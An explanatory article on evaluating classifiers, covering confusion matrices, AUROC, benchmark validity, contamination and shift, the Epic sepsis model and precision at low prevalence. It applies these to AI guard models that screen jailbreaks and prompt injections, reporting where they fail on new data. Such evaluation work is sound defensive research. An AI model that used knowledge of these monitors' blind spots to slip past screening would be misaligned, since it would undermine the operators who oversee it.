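# Benchmark results, certified accuracy and production readiness of classifiers

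## What is measured when a classifier is tested

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a set of classes. Spam filters sort email into spam and legitimate mail, face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person, and medical classifiers separate scans that show a disease from those that do not. Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems also use classifiers called guard models, which screen what users send to the system, or what the system produces, for harmful content and for attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the system's safety training).

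Developers test a classifier by running it on examples whose right answers they already know and counting the mistakes. They often summarize the result as a single number, such as 98% accuracy. How well that number predicts the classifier's performance in use depends on what the testers counted and how closely the test resembled the use. Sometimes the classifier is right far less often on live traffic than it was in the test.

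### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Many classifiers give each input a score and flag the input if its score is above a separately set threshold. Google's lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder. With the threshold at 0.95, only the first one does, although the model is the same. Raising the threshold generally reduces both false alarms and correct catches, so whoever sets it is deciding whether false alarms or misses are worse.

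Both kinds of guard-model error matter to users. *TRACE* (2026) is a test set for classifiers that screen the prompts, reasoning and answers of AI models. According to the paper, a guard that flags too much safe content makes the product worse to use, and a guard that misses too much unsafe content exposes users to it.

Take an invented content filter. Its testers collect 1,000 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones, fix a threshold and run the filter on all 2,000. The filter flags 900 of the harmful messages and 10 of the harmless ones. A table of the four possible outcomes, known as a confusion matrix, holds the whole result:

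| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 910 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,090 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, (900 + 990) / 2,000, or 94.5%. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the filter flagged, 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Other fields call it recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flagged, 10 / 1,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were harmful, 900 / 910, or about 98.9%.

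Two filters can have the same accuracy but make very different errors. Suppose a competing filter catches 990 of the harmful messages but also flags 100 of the harmless ones. It too makes 1,890 correct decisions out of 2,000, an accuracy of 94.5%. But it misses a tenth as many harmful messages as the first filter and blocks ten times as many harmless ones, so most operators would prefer one to the other.

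The testers also chose the mix of messages, half harmful and half harmless. Accuracy and precision depend on that mix, but the detection rate and the false positive rate do not, because each comes from a single column of the table. At these two rates, accuracy stays between 90% and 99% whatever the mix, while precision can fall much further when harmful messages are rare.

AUROC, a common measure, is calculated across all possible thresholds rather than from a single confusion matrix. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. Google's *Classification* lesson explains that this area equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

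The invented filter's matrix gives only one point on the curve, but that is enough to set bounds on the AUROC. The test contains a million possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. In 891,000 of them (900 × 990), the filter flagged the harmful message and passed the harmless one, so the harmful message must have scored higher. In 1,000 pairs (100 × 10), the order was reversed. In the remaining 108,000 pairs, both messages fell on the same side of the threshold, and the matrix does not show which scored higher. The AUROC is therefore between 0.891 and 0.999. Conversely, a published AUROC does not determine the detection rate or the false positive rate at the threshold an operator picks.

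Developers of guard models often also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate (94.2% for the invented filter). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a typical case, presents a guard model with freely available weights. The model's four-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 92.1 across seven safety benchmarks, with 92.3 precision and 92.2 recall, but its F1 on individual benchmarks ranged from 84.5 to 100. F1, precision and recall all leave out the true negatives, so a reader can't work out from them how often the guard would block a harmless message without also knowing what share of the benchmark messages are harmless.

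### Public benchmarks and reference evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed, usually public, set of labelled examples on which developers score and compare classifiers. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025): a problem to solve, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their standard example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, and researchers regard it as solved.

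Freiesleben and Zezulka trace benchmarking to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded AI projects for years without a good way to tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s it began to set concrete problems with public training data and to score the entries on data held back from the competitors. Benchmarks thus began as a way for a funder to judge progress, and were later used to forecast how a product would perform for its customers.

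Guard models have their own public benchmarks, which differ in content. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, uses five for prompts. SimpleSafetyTests consists of unambiguous cases, HarmBench targets resistance to attacks, Aegis 2.0 covers a broad range of harm categories, WildGuardTest mixes harmful and benign prompts, and OpenAI Moderation follows a written content policy. For AI systems' responses, *GLiGuard* adds sets such as XSTest, which targets over-refusal (treating safe requests as harmful). A score of 98% on SimpleSafetyTests therefore measures something different from a score of 98% on HarmBench. To compare models, testers also have to map any output other than a yes or no to the benchmark's labels before scoring it.

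A developer can download a public benchmark's data, run the test and publish the result. The developer can also try twenty versions of the classifier and report the best score, and some test items may have been included in the training data by accident.

In a reference evaluation, an independent body runs the test under one protocol, often on data that the developers cannot see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done this for face recognition for many years. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* used "sequestered" data, meaning data kept away from the participants.

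*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the later, continuous version of the test. Developers sent finished software to NIST, which ran it as a black box on its own computers. NIST supplied no training images and barred the software from adapting to the test images or contacting a server. Before testing, NIST checked that the software gave the same outputs on NIST's computers as on the developer's. Each developer could submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast anyone could tune a product to the test. The same limit applies under the programme's new names, FRTE and FATE, according to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated April 2025).

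NIST is now extending the approach beyond faces. In July 2026, it published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026), a programme in which outside organisations contribute unreleased datasets and developers volunteer their models. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in video, so they do not yet cover guard models. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. Secret test data and a neutral tester prevent developers from tuning to the test, but the data may still differ from a particular buyer's inputs.

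### Three claims about a tested classifier

People who write about classifiers often go from "it scored X" to "its accuracy is certified" to "it is ready for production" as if each statement implied the next.

A benchmark score records how a given version of a classifier, at a given threshold, answered certain examples. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that such a score can refer to. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions, and its margin of error is wider because the benchmark is only one selection from that universe. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A score can also be misread when its subject matter is described loosely. NIST gives the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning"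 that rests on a measurement of how often a model answers maths problems correctly. The same concern applies to a guard model's score for "safety".

"Its accuracy is certified" can mean any of three things, and a speaker who does not say which has not said much:

- A statistical guarantee is a bound on the error rate that holds with stated confidence for inputs drawn from the tested distribution.
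- Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a proof that no change of a stated size would alter the answer.
- Official certification is a statement by an authorised body that a product meets a written standard or legal requirement.

NIST states that it does not approve or endorse the products it tests, including those listed in its results tables.

"It is ready for production" means that a whole running system stays within stated limits on errors, cost and failure in a particular setting. The organisation that will use the system has to set those limits. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments, accordingly builds each one around an organisation's own objectives. The invented filter's false positive rate of 1% might be acceptable where a person reviews every flag, but unacceptable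 where each flag locks a customer's account. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance on running benchmarks, describes them as a common instrument that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### From 98% on the benchmark to 98% in use

Most readers of a benchmark score infer, often without noticing, that a classifier that was right on 98% of the benchmark will be right 98% of the time in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine such inferences using a method from educational testing, where people also use exam marks to draw conclusions about something other than the exam. They write the general form as *M ∧ A → I*, meaning that a measurement *M* yields an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*.

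The narrowest inference from a benchmark result is to performance on more data like the benchmark, and its assumptions are well known. The empirical error is the share of mistakes on the test set. The expected error is the average error over an endless supply of new inputs from the same source. The empirical error is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test data are independent of the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. Inferring performance in live use requires a longer list of six premises.

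1. **The benchmark has enough items.** A score of 98% can mean 49 right answers out of 50 or 4,900 out of 5,000. With 50 items, one more mistake would have made it 96%.

2. **The labels are correct.** The score measures agreement with the labels, whatever they are. Correctness is not always clear-cut: Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of the images in ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, have several plausible labels where the benchmark allows one. For a guard model, "harmful" has to mean the same thing to the people who labelled the benchmark and to the operator.

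3. **Live inputs are of the same kind as the test inputs.** They have to match in language, length, subject and anything else that affects the score. They also have to be equally new to the classifier, which rules out test items that it met in training.

4. **The threshold and the prevalence are the same.** Prevalence is the share of all inputs that truly belong to the class the classifier looks for. Accuracy equals prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate). A new threshold changes the two rates, and a new mix of traffic changes the weights.

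5. **Nobody adapts their inputs to the classifier.** Benchmark items stay as they are. A person who wants a forbidden answer can reword a blocked request and try again.

6. **The running system behaves like the tested model.** The live product might cut off long messages, skip the check when traffic is heavy, or run a smaller version of the model to save money. NIST's comparison of outputs before its face recognition tests guards against a mismatch of this sort, though only between the developer's computers and NIST's.

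Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the psychometrician Michael Kane, compare the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because one faulty step can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold. Repeating the test does not fix a faulty step. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure.

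A false premise removes the reason to expect the benchmark figure in use, but it does not always mean that the classifier will do worse. If only 1% of live messages were harmful and the invented filter's two error rates stayed the same, its accuracy would rise from 94.5% to 98.9%, though it would still miss one harmful message in ten. The publisher of a benchmark can count its items and recheck its labels, but checking the other four premises takes knowledge of the live system and its traffic, which usually only the operator has.

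## Why scores fall on data from a new source

Two of the six premises concern how well a benchmark matches an operator's own traffic. The labels must be correct, and live inputs must be of the same kind as the test inputs. Researchers check both premises by scoring a classifier on data from a source its developer did not use. The score usually falls, by more than half for some guard models.

Suppose the invented content filter did well on a benchmark of forum posts but made many more mistakes when a bank ran it on customer chats. There are four possible explanations, and more than one can apply.

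- Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which testers scored a classifier and those it meets in use. The bank's customers write about accounts and fraud, in shorter messages and perhaps in other languages. In symbols, the testers drew inputs *x* with labels *y* from a distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), while the bank's traffic follows a different one, *Q*(*x*, *y*). Both scores can then be correct, each for its own data.
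- Contamination means that test items were also in the training data. The benchmark score is then too high even for forum posts, because the filter had already met some of the answers. Fresh posts from the same forum would reveal the problem.
- Label error means that some of the labels are wrong. A related problem arises when two groups of annotators apply different rules about what counts as harmful. The filter may work equally well in both places and still get a lower score in one of them.
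- Shortcut learning is reliance on a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but is not the reason for it. If most of the harmful posts came from one forum that adds a footer to every post, a filter can score well by detecting the footer. An ordinary test split does not expose this, because the test posts carry the footer too. The shortcut fails when the source changes.

### Labels that follow different rules

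The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much a classifier's score depends on the labelling rules. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. An operator can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts with permissive labels, the eight-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, whose annotators were stricter, strict mode scores higher, with an F1 of 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode.

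The headline average for this version, 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, uses the better mode's score on each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 that the Qwen Team lists for a competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. An operator can choose the mode that suits its policy, but it cannot switch modes for each message to match how a grader would judge it.

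*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) took most of its test data from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets that an automated tool had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. Snippets scoring above a chosen cut-off counted as unsafe. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the unsafe share of the benchmark from 90.6% to 24.5%. It also reduced the precision of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from 96.5% to 33.8%, although the model's answers had not changed.

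Human annotators and AI models also disagree about individual items. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine safety datasets under a single scheme with 15 categories of harm. Three AI models from different companies labelled each item separately, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed. Human annotators settled the remaining 12,327 items, or 38%. The models had to agree on the categories as well as on whether the item was safe, so they disagreed about safety on fewer than 38% of the items.

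Even a small difference between the benchmark's labeling rules and the operator's matters for a classifier that scores 98%. If the operator's reviewers would reverse 5% of the benchmark's safe and unsafe labels, the classifier's accuracy by the operator's rules is between 93% and 97%.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Developers usually measure performance on unseen data by setting aside a random part of their collection for testing. If the collection combines several datasets, both the training and test parts contain items from each one. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) examined how much this inflates the scores of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions planted in an email or other document to hijack an AI system that reads it.

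Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that read the internal activity of a language model as it processes a prompt. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a classifier on 17 of the datasets and tests it on the remaining one, leaving out each dataset in turn.

1. Merge datasets that are near copies in form. Two of the 18 used an identical password-guarding setup, which left 17.
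2. Run every prompt through a language model (Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiment) and record its activations at the end of the user's message.
3. Set one dataset aside completely and train a probe on the other 16 to separate malicious prompts from benign ones.
4. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
5. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn, which takes 17 separately trained probes.
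6. Pool the scores, calculate the AUROC and compare it with the result of an ordinary random split.

Five-fold cross-validation, the ordinary method, gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912, a gap of 8.4 points. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models and found gaps of 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

Some of that gap may come from pooling. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, each dataset's scores come from a different probe, and a score of 0.7 from one probe need not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The accuracy figures for single datasets avoid this problem, though they depend on a fixed threshold, and thresholds often fail to transfer too. Six datasets came with official test sets, which allow a direct comparison:

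| Dataset | Accuracy, other items from this dataset in training | Accuracy, whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use somewhat different samples from each dataset, so the small gaps between them are not precise, but the large ones would matter to any operator. The Enron dataset consists of office emails and contains no attacks, so every email the probe flags is a false positive. The probe flagged 0.8% of the emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none.

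Shortcuts are a likely cause. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe can often classify a prompt correctly just by recognizing its source. The source is easy to recognize, since a separate classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time. But single-class datasets are not the whole explanation, because Fomin still found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

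To look for shortcuts directly, he used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, each ideally standing for one concept. A probe trained on these features gives each feature *j* a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*. Leaving out dataset *i* and retraining gives a new weight, *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup>. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio of new weight to old over all the datasets:

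*r<sub>j</sub>* = min<sub>*i*</sub> ( *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> / *w<sub>j</sub>* )

A feature that keeps nearly all its weight (a retention near 1) when one dataset is left out of the training data is useful whichever datasets are included. A feature that loses more than half its weight, or changes sign, counts as a shortcut. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for one language model, and the share was 44% for another. For the first model, the share rises from 14% to 56% as the minimum retention required rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

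When Fomin removed all 14 of these shortcuts, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them. He does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources. The best raised average accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 points and the worst lowered it by 1.75.

The method can also misjudge how well a classifier will do on live traffic. A held-out dataset may closely resemble one that stayed in the training data, which makes the gap look too small. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist largely of plain harmful requests. The probes caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both together. The public datasets may also differ from an operator's traffic in ways that make the estimate too pessimistic. None of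 the prompts came from an attacker trying to get past these particular probes.

### A suspected case of contamination

A classifier that does perfectly on public data and fails on new data may have memorized the public data. *GuardNet* (2026) draws that conclusion about ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector. The detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data. On JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts that *GuardNet* describes as unseen by the detector, it caught none of the harmful prompts, so its F1 was 0.000.

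A simpler explanation for the zero is that ProtectAI v2 is a prompt-injection detector, while the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests for harmful things, such as a phishing email. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector on several kinds of malicious prompt. It caught all the attempts to extract a password and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but only 8.0% of the injections hidden in documents and none of the plain harmful requests. Because its developers trained it to look for something else, the detector could score zero on JBB-Behaviors even if it had memorized nothing. The perfect score on overlapping data is still suspicious, but the zero adds little evidence of memorization.

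A better test for contamination compares items that were in the training data with new items of the same kind, labelled under the same rules. Outsiders can rarely run it, because most developers of guard models do not publish all their training data.

### Qwen3Guard on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell just 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark scores may be misleading because of contamination, but acknowledges that he cannot prove this and that a shift in the prompts could also explain the fall.

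The new prompts were few, and the expected answer was "refuse" for 135 of them and "allow" for only 10. Young's team wrote the prompts, and he notes that this may have favoured styles of attack that they expected to work. The request is framed as research in 47 prompts and as corporate business in 28. Most of the other categories have ten prompts each.

The public prompts had a very different mix, with about 800 harmful and 500 harmless. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore has a much higher accuracy on the public set than on the new one, even if its behaviour is the same on both. Young also gives each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which is enough to work out its detection rates to within a few points:

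| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, almost entirely because the two sets had different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. It caught about the same share of the harmful prompts in both. Qwen3Guard's loss reflects worse detection, since the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from about 90% to about a third.

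Granite Guardian's small loss of 6.5 points is weak evidence that it copes well with new data. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points either way, so the loss could be chance. The model also classified only half of the harmful prompts and two-thirds of the harmless ones correctly overall, so its score had less room to fall. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

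The labels also cast doubt on Qwen3Guard's result. Young's published examples include a customer requesting a late refund because a grandmother has died, and a student asking about the symptoms of common poisons for a toxicology exam. The toxicology question belongs to the borderline category, and the error rates he reports imply that most or all of the ten prompts in that category were labelled "refuse". His annotators agreed closely with one another, but a guard built to another policy could reasonably let many of these prompts through. Qwen3Guard's published policy covers violence, crime, self-harm and similar categories but does not mention refund rules. The fall from 91.0% to 33.8% therefore reflects changes in style, labelling rules and the share of harmful prompts, and possibly some contamination, and the study cannot separate these effects.

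A few months later, Harsh and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing 14 guard models on 79,331 texts from four public datasets. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best recall, 83.97%. This is consistent with Young, who also found a Qwen3Guard model in first place on public data. Harsh and colleagues did not test the models on newly written prompts, where Qwen3Guard's score could have dropped.

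The reported recall also measures something narrower than overall quality. It counts "controversial" as unsafe, and counting it as safe instead lowers recall to 46.75% and moves the model from first place to tenth. The high recall came with many false positives, since the published precision of 68.79% implies that the model flagged about 46% of the safe texts. On StrongREJECT, a small set of forbidden requests, the model caught 54.55%, while the next four models in the ranking caught all or nearly all of them.

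Mo and colleagues ran a test that removes some of these complications. They had already relabelled all nine datasets under one scheme, so differences between the original annotators' policies matter much less. They set aside two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and trained several guard models further on part of the other seven. Qwen3Guard-8B then had an F1 of 91.26 on unused items from those seven datasets and 36.94 on the two held-out datasets.

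The share of unsafe items changed here too, and F1 is sensitive to that share. Overall accuracy fell much less than F1, from 88.99% to 81.45%. Together, the accuracy and F1 figures imply that at least 57% of the items in the first test were unsafe, compared with at most 24% in the second. They also imply that the model detected at least 84% of the unsafe items from familiar sources and no more than about 36% of those from new sources. The model therefore did miss most of the unsafe items from new sources, and differences between the original labels cannot easily explain that.

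### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how classifiers perform at new sites, because hospitals record what later happened to each patient. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of US hospitals have installed the model. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

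*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Part of the drop comes from how cases are labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the study team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that his team and Epic defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. To treat patients early, a hospital needs to know when sepsis begins, which billing codes do not record well.

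Later studies confirmed the low average and showed that the result depends heavily on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between results. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in outside evaluations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

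The first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital, so the differences between hospitals must come from their patients, their records and the researchers' methods. Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it trains on each hospital's own data and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. This large improvement is consistent with the idea that both the source of the data and the labels had lowered the first version's scores. But Epic also changed the type of model, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. Results still varied considerably between institutions, and the researchers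 advise each hospital to validate the model locally.

### When rankings survive

Defenders of benchmarks reasonably argue that a buyer mainly wants to know which classifier to choose, and that the best one on the benchmark may still be the best in use even if every score falls on new data.

Most of the evidence comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) introduced a new test set, ImageNetV2, built by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed, so years of tuning to the same public test had not distorted the ranking much. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) later traced most of the drop to a subtle difference in how the two teams had selected images, so even a careful copy of a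 benchmark can be harder than the original.

Some results suggest that the ranking of guard models also depends on the data source. Harsh and colleagues report that their rankings were consistent between RealToxicityPrompts and the other three datasets combined, where BeaverTails supplies 98% of the items. The Qwen model did rank first on both RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails, but the order below it was less stable. Among the top five models, MD-Judge was last on RealToxicityPrompts and second on BeaverTails.

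In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on AI-generated examples from eight domains, including finance, law and social media. Models that did well in one subdomain tended to do well in the others within the same domain, but the best model changed from domain to domain. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models had the best F1 for finance (90.4), but another system led in all three parts of social media. LlamaGuard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on examples based on the EU AI Act.

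Bigger changes of source can change the ranking of models almost completely. In Young's study, Qwen3Guard fell from first on the public prompts to fifth of nine on the new ones, and the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The changed mix and the doubtful labels account for some of that, but Mo and colleagues saw something similar with more consistent labels. On familiar sources, four of their retrained guard models had F1 scores between 90.46 and 91.38. On the held-out sources, the model that had scored lowest of the four on familiar sources came first, and the four scores ranged from 36.94 to 66.11.

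Scores can also fall when the type of input changes. *TRACE* compares guard models on user prompts and on reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some AI models produce before they answer. WildGuard and NemotronGuard had similar F1 scores on prompts, 86.37 and 85.99. On reasoning traces, WildGuard's score fell to 59.63 and NemotronGuard's to 77.74.

The image classifiers that kept their order on ImageNetV2 were all trained on the same task with the same kind of labels, and the new images were collected by closely copying the original procedure. Guard models come from companies with different training data and different ideas of what is harmful, so their order may be less stable on new data. A benchmark ranking is therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, especially where the leads are large and the benchmark covers the operator's domain and type of input. A one-point lead is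 a poor reason to choose one guard model over another.

An operator with a limit to meet needs to know a classifier's absolute score, not just its rank. A hospital that can tolerate only a certain number of missed sepsis cases gains little from knowing that every other product would miss more. Even the best of the four retrained models had an F1 of only 66.11 on the held-out data of Mo and colleagues.

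## Thresholds, false positives and rare cases

The prevalence of harmful messages is rarely the same in live use as in a guard model's benchmark. Harmful messages made up half of the invented content filter's test, but on a service with mostly ordinary users, perhaps one message in several thousand is harmful. Even if the filter's two error rates stay exactly as measured, that difference can produce more than a hundred false alarms for every correct flag.

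### Precision when harmful messages are rare

An operator looking at a flagged message wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. Bayes' rule gives this probability, the precision, from the detection rate *d*, the false positive rate *f* and the prevalence *π*. Harmful messages that the filter flags make up a share *πd* of all traffic, and harmless messages that it flags make up (1 − *π*)*f*. Precision is the harmful part of that total:

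precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

For the invented filter's balanced test, with *d* at 90% and *f* at 1%, the formula gives the same 98.9% as the confusion matrix.

Suppose an operator runs the filter at the same threshold on 10 million messages, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages, but it also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, which is 99,990 messages. Only 900 of the 100,890 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. A moderator who spent one minute on each flag would need about 1,700 hours to find the 900 harmful messages.

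If the false positive rate were 0.05% and the detection rate still 90%, the classifier would raise about 5,000 false alarms and its precision would be 15.3%. The moderator would need about 98 hours. An improvement like this generally requires a better classifier, because a stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate.

| Prevalence | Precision, false positive rate 1% | Precision, false positive rate 0.05% |
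| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 64.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 15.3% |

Raising the detection rate, *d*, would hardly improve precision. A filter that caught all 1,000 harmful messages and still flagged 1% of the harmless ones would have a precision of 1.0% instead of 0.9%. The odds that a flagged message is harmful equal the odds for any message, here 1 to 9,999, multiplied by *d* / *f*, where *f* is the false positive rate. Since *d* is already 0.9 and cannot exceed 1, only a lower *f* can raise precision much. For half of the flags to be correct with *d* at 0.9, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless message in 11,000.

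None of this shows in the filter's accuracy, which is 99.0% on these 10 million messages. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

Some classifiers do achieve high precision on rare cases. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct, a precision of 99.5%. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned roughly three million faces and produced about one correct alert for every 1,500. Precision is high despite such rare targets because the false positive rate is more than 3,000 times lower than the invented filter's.

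Low precision can also be tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check. The invented filter flags about 101,000 of 10 million messages, and 1 in 112 of those is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. A second check with the same error rates would leave 810 harmful messages among about 1,810 flags, a precision of 45%, if its errors were independent of the first check's. This is a strong assumption, because a harmless message that looks harmful enough for the first check to flag is more likely than most to be flagged by the second.

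### A false positive budget that did not carry over

To limit false positives, developers often decide what share of harmless inputs the classifier may flag, score a sample of harmless inputs, and set the threshold so that only this share scores above it. With a 5% limit and a sample of 200 prompts, ten prompts score above the threshold. For a limit *α* and a sample *C*, the threshold is the (1 − *α*) quantile of the scores in *C*. The method works for new prompts that resemble the sample.

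In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested whether such a budget also holds for real users. They studied four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activity: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe. They ran each on four small chat models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks. For comparison, they added a simple filter that measures how unusual a prompt's text is.

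The researchers set thresholds to allow a 5% false positive rate, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts when they checked it on Llama-2. On harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users, its rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Counting the text filter as a detector, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded 5% on ToxicChat, as did 19 of 20 on WildChat, another set of real conversations.

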